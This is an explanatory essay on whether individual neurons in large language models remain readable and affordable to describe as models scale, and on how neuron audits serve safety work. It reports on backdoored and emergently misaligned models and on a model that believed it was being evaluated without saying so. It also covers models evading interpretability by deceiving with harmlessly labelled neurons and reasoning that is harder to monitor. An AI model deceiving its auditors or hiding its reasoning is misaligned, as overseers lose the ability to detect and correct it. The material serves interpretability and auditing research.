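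Explainer quality is now the easiest of these problems to address. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods. At the same price per explanation, explaining all 524,000 neurons in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used would cost about \$450. Researchers could afford to repeat the comparison of explanation scores across a whole family of models, using a modern explainer and texts from the full range of each neuron's activations.

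## Does selectivity make frontier models easier to interpret

Much of the interest in selective neurons comes from people who want to know how frontier models, the most capable models, work internally. A neuron that responds to one thing is easier to describe than one that responds to ten. But larger models have more neurons to describe, and describing each one would not explain how they produce an answer together.

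### Crisp concepts, then alien ones

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an early optimistic forecast by Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret, while somewhat more capable ones are much harder. Olah's theory was that these harder models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations. More capable models should therefore have crisper concepts. Olah expected that around human-level performance, concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

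Hubinger's post gives the example of InceptionV1 being more interpretable than AlexNet, but those two image classifiers differ in architecture as well as capability. Later evidence is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues compared 835 vision models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower on interpretability. But Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. This supports a link between better learning and clearer concepts, but not between size and clarity, because the model's size stayed the same.

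Even if Olah was right, a model need not develop alien concepts in every subject at once. It could be far better than people at predicting how proteins fold and still be mediocre at planning a dinner. An auditor might then be able to interpret most of its neurons, and fail mainly in the subjects where the model is strongest.

Hubinger thought the expected decline depends on the reader being an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up. People could check the assistant's explanation of an alien concept by testing whether it predicts when the neuron is active. They would find it harder to judge whether a concept they don't understand is dangerous.

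### What cleaner neurons save a reader

More selective neurons have shorter individual descriptions, but the full list of descriptions isn't necessarily shorter. Describing 1,000 neurons that each respond to five unrelated features takes 5,000 entries, and so does describing 5,000 neurons that each respond to one feature.

Clean neurons save work when someone uses the list. If a clean neuron is active, the reader knows which feature is present, but an active mixed neuron leaves five candidates. Ten active mixed neurons leave $5^{10}$ combinations, or almost 10 million, before the reader uses other evidence to rule any out.

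AI models can now write descriptions of individual neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to do this and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used also ran experiments on each neuron. These agents could describe a neuron's activity most precisely when it was strong, which is also when the rest of the model depended on it most.

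A good description of what activates a neuron can still miss its effect on the output, as Shone and Dunlap found for the Llama neuron that adds "John". A full description must therefore cover both, which adds work for every neuron.

### The price of describing every neuron

Describing every neuron in a model costs the number of neurons times the price of one description. EleutherAI estimates that describing a sparse autoencoder feature costs \$0.00087 with an open explainer model and \$0.13 with earlier methods. Based on figures that inneratom-ai reports, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest has about 1.33 million. The last row of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that agents that run experiments cost \$1 per neuron.

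| | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 37,000 | 1,330,000 |
| Open explainer model, \$0.00087 each | \$32 | \$1,150 |
| Earlier methods, \$0.13 each | \$4,900 | \$177,000 |
| Agents with experiments, \$1 each | \$37,000 | \$1,330,000 |

The larger model has 100 times as many parameters but only 36 times as many neurons, so the cost grows more slowly than the parameter count. Describing both poles of each neuron would double every figure. Even so, a model with 100 million neurons would cost only about \$170,000 at the lowest price.

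Experiments on every neuron are feasible too. The *Neuron Persona Library* raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, and recorded how the model answered a question about who it was.

Using the descriptions may be a bigger problem than paying for them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. At one second per description, a person would need about 4 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the small model, and about 79 hours in the large one. An AI assistant could summarise the descriptions, but then people would have to check the summary.

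### What a larger model makes harder to find

Describing a neuron requires inputs that activate it, and collecting them takes more computation when the feature is rare. Finding 20 examples of a feature that appears once in a billion tokens means searching about 20 billion tokens. Running a dense model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the search takes about $10^{19}$ operations in a model with 270 million parameters and $10^{21}$ in one with 27 billion. If the larger model's new features are also ten times as rare, finding them takes 1,000 times as much computation as the search in the smaller model.

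One advantage of neurons over sparse autoencoders is that they already exist, whereas a dictionary has to be very large before it contains a latent for a rare concept. An agent can also write test texts instead of searching for them. Tigges and colleagues' agents did this successfully, but they started from existing descriptions. For a neuron that has never been active in the available text, an agent would have to start from the weights, which at least show what the neuron would add to the output.

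The shrinking share of Rosetta neurons raises a different problem. If the isolation theory is right, the most important features get their own neurons and the rest share neurons. An auditor who read only the neurons with a single feature would understand the model's common behaviour well but its rare behaviour badly. This matters in safety work because the rare behaviour may be the reason for the audit. If Cammarata is right that neurons are selective at every size, this problem mostly disappears, and only the difficulty of finding examples remains.

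### Readable parts with misleading connections

Someone who understands every neuron still has to work out which neurons influence which. Two parts of a transformer can interact through the residual stream even if they are several layers apart. If one part writes along direction $d_i$ and another reads along direction $e_j$, the strength of the direct connection between them is

$$V_{ij} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

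Researchers call a connection between two parts of a model a virtual weight if it is a product of the model's weights and isn't itself stored. The residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all the directions apart, so many parts are connected for no useful reason. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it connects two interpretable parts but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

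In August 2026, they showed such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Polysemantic units can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meaning is clear.

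Turner and colleagues then replaced the tiny model's neurons with transcoder features and wrote out all the connections, about 331 million of them. They measured a connection's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises without it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 but still left about 50 million connections. They estimated that 2.4% of the connections would preserve 90% of the helpful effect, but that is still about 8 million connections, more than the original model's number of parameters.

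The great majority of the connections that changed predictions most were helpful, so sorting by effectiveness is a reasonable way to find the important ones. Sorting by raw strength is much less reliable. The strongest connections made sense for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but a feature for the ends of European words had strong connections to Arabic script. Turner and colleagues warn that their measures don't scale well to frontier models. They expect more progress from choosing better parts than from improving how the connections are filtered.

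Interference weights could become a bigger or smaller problem in larger models, depending on how the strength of real connections changes with model size. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has about 524,000 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons' directions were random and had a length of 1, a neuron's connections to the others would have a typical strength of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, by chance. About 360 of them would exceed 0.05, so a real connection of that strength would be hard to pick out. With twice the width and four times as many neurons, only about 6 chance connections would exceed 0.05. But if real connections weakened in proportion to the chance ones, about 1,440 chance connections would exceed the strength of the weakened real one.

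The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model has roughly 700 million pairs of neurons and the largest roughly 900 billion. At EleutherAI's lowest price, describing every pair would cost about \$600,000 for the small model and almost \$800 million for the large one. Most pairs surely don't matter, but finding the ones that do requires measurements like those of Turner and colleagues.

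One way to avoid the problem is to explain a single output at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was the main reason their group studied attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at a particular output. These graphs leave out connections that play no part in that output. However, a graph for one prompt doesn't show what the model will do on another.

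Neurons work well for this kind of tracing on narrow tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. This computation is readable because we know both the neurons and their joint effect. But grammatical agreement is a simple rule, and a decision to mislead a user may involve many more parts.

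### What neurons have done for safety work

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could replace tools that developers normally have to train, such as classifiers that learn to detect harmful text from labelled examples. They had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the concepts they added to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

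With plenty of labeled examples, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer should outperform the layer's best single neuron. It could put all its weight on that neuron, so it shouldn't do worse on similar text. Single neurons are more useful when there are few labels, for instance when a new kind of misuse has just appeared. Repeating the comparison across one family of models would show whether the gap between the classifier and the best neuron narrows as models grow.

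Neurons did better at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Their output vectors steered about as well as vectors from trained methods. This is encouraging because an auditor can use the same neuron to detect a concept and to test how strengthening that concept changes the model's behaviour.

However, a vector's effect can depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have these effects, so the output vectors of ordinary neurons may be more predictable. But the results show that a vector's label doesn't guarantee its effect at another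 strength or in combination with other vectors.

The auditing results may matter most for safety. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had trained to misbehave and compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training. Some models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours brought out by a trigger in the input. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. A third group had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, which researchers call subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

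According to Shone and Dunlap, fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons already had. Descriptions of neurons from before fine-tuning should therefore still be useful afterwards, so comparing the two versions of the model takes less work. But the comparison requires an earlier version without the fault. A fault that arose during the original training would be in both versions, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

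They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying neurons helped them see how. Someone who tested the models only by asking them questions could easily miss this.

All such audits assume that the model isn't working against them. Hubinger's 2019 post made this exception for models that try to deceive interpretability tools. It also warned that if developers reward a model for looking transparent, it may learn to look transparent without being transparent. Developers could be tempted to make that mistake when neurons are clearly labelled. If training penalised the model whenever a neuron labelled "deception" was active, the model might learn to deceive using neurons with harmless labels.

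### Ordinary text and unusual situations

Researchers mostly describe neurons using ordinary text, but people worry most about what models do in situations that nobody has tested. testingthewaters therefore argues that the choice of texts is crucial, and proposes that an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Ordinary text is a weak test because the model's behaviour is often predictable from the prompt alone. Better tests would include strings of tokens that make models behave erratically, and the system prompts and written principles that developers train their models to follow.

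The size of the gap depends on how rare the unusual inputs are. If a neuron has a second function that appears once in 100 billion tokens, a corpus of 10 billion tokens has about a 10% chance of containing an example. If one in a thousand neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model had such a function, or about 1,330 neurons, an audit with that corpus would miss it in about 1,200 of them, even though the audit's descriptions could be accurate for nearly every token in the corpus. A backdoor is the extreme case, since its trigger may never appear in ordinary text.

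This problem could grow with model size. If larger models use much of their extra capacity for rarer features, as experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest, the same corpus leaves more of their features untested.

Descriptions of what neurons write may stay accurate on unusual prompts more often than descriptions of what activates them, because a prompt can't change a neuron's output vector. Later layers could still use that vector differently, though. Testing whether a neuron's output keeps its usual meaning on gibberish and jailbreak attempts would answer much of the objection.

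### How far the public evidence reaches

Most public comparisons of neurons across model sizes stop at around 30 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues went up to about 30 billion, inneratom-ai to 35 billion, and Voita and colleagues to 66 billion with the older OPT models. Cammarata reports that neurons in Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters, are about as readable as those in Qwen3-32B. If a systematic audit confirms this, it will be the best evidence that very large models still have readable neurons.

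Extending the trends to a trillion-parameter model isn't unreasonable, since the Gemma 3 measurements cover a hundredfold range and going from 35 billion to a trillion is a further factor of about 29. The greater risk is that frontier models differ in ways other than size. The exceptions among OPT and DINOv3 suggest that architecture or training can matter as much as size, and laboratories don't publish all the details of their best models. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the new results apply to frontier architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the results to carry over.

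Laboratories have published little about the neurons in their largest models. The measurement of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024 and used older tools. More recent work on frontier models often studies units other than neurons.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from those words. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

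With this approach, one description covers the residual stream at one token, however many neurons contributed to it, so nobody has to read 286,000 neuron labels. But the model that writes the description is itself a large network that nobody fully understands, and its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A neuron's activation is part of the computation of the model being studied, so a reader only has to worry about whether the neuron's label is right.

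Interpretability teams have also changed their goals. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now puts more effort into research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

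One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The less a model writes down, the more developers need to read its activations, and they can't wait for a complete list of the model's parts. A monitor only has to detect its target behaviour, so it could use a few well-understood neurons, a trained classifier or a written description of the activations, whichever works best. Lindsey's reasons don't include a finding that neurons are unreadable.

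Laboratories could fill part of the gap in public evidence with little effort by scoring a few thousand random neurons from each generation of a model, using the same explainer and texts each time. They could publish the distribution of scores without releasing any weights.
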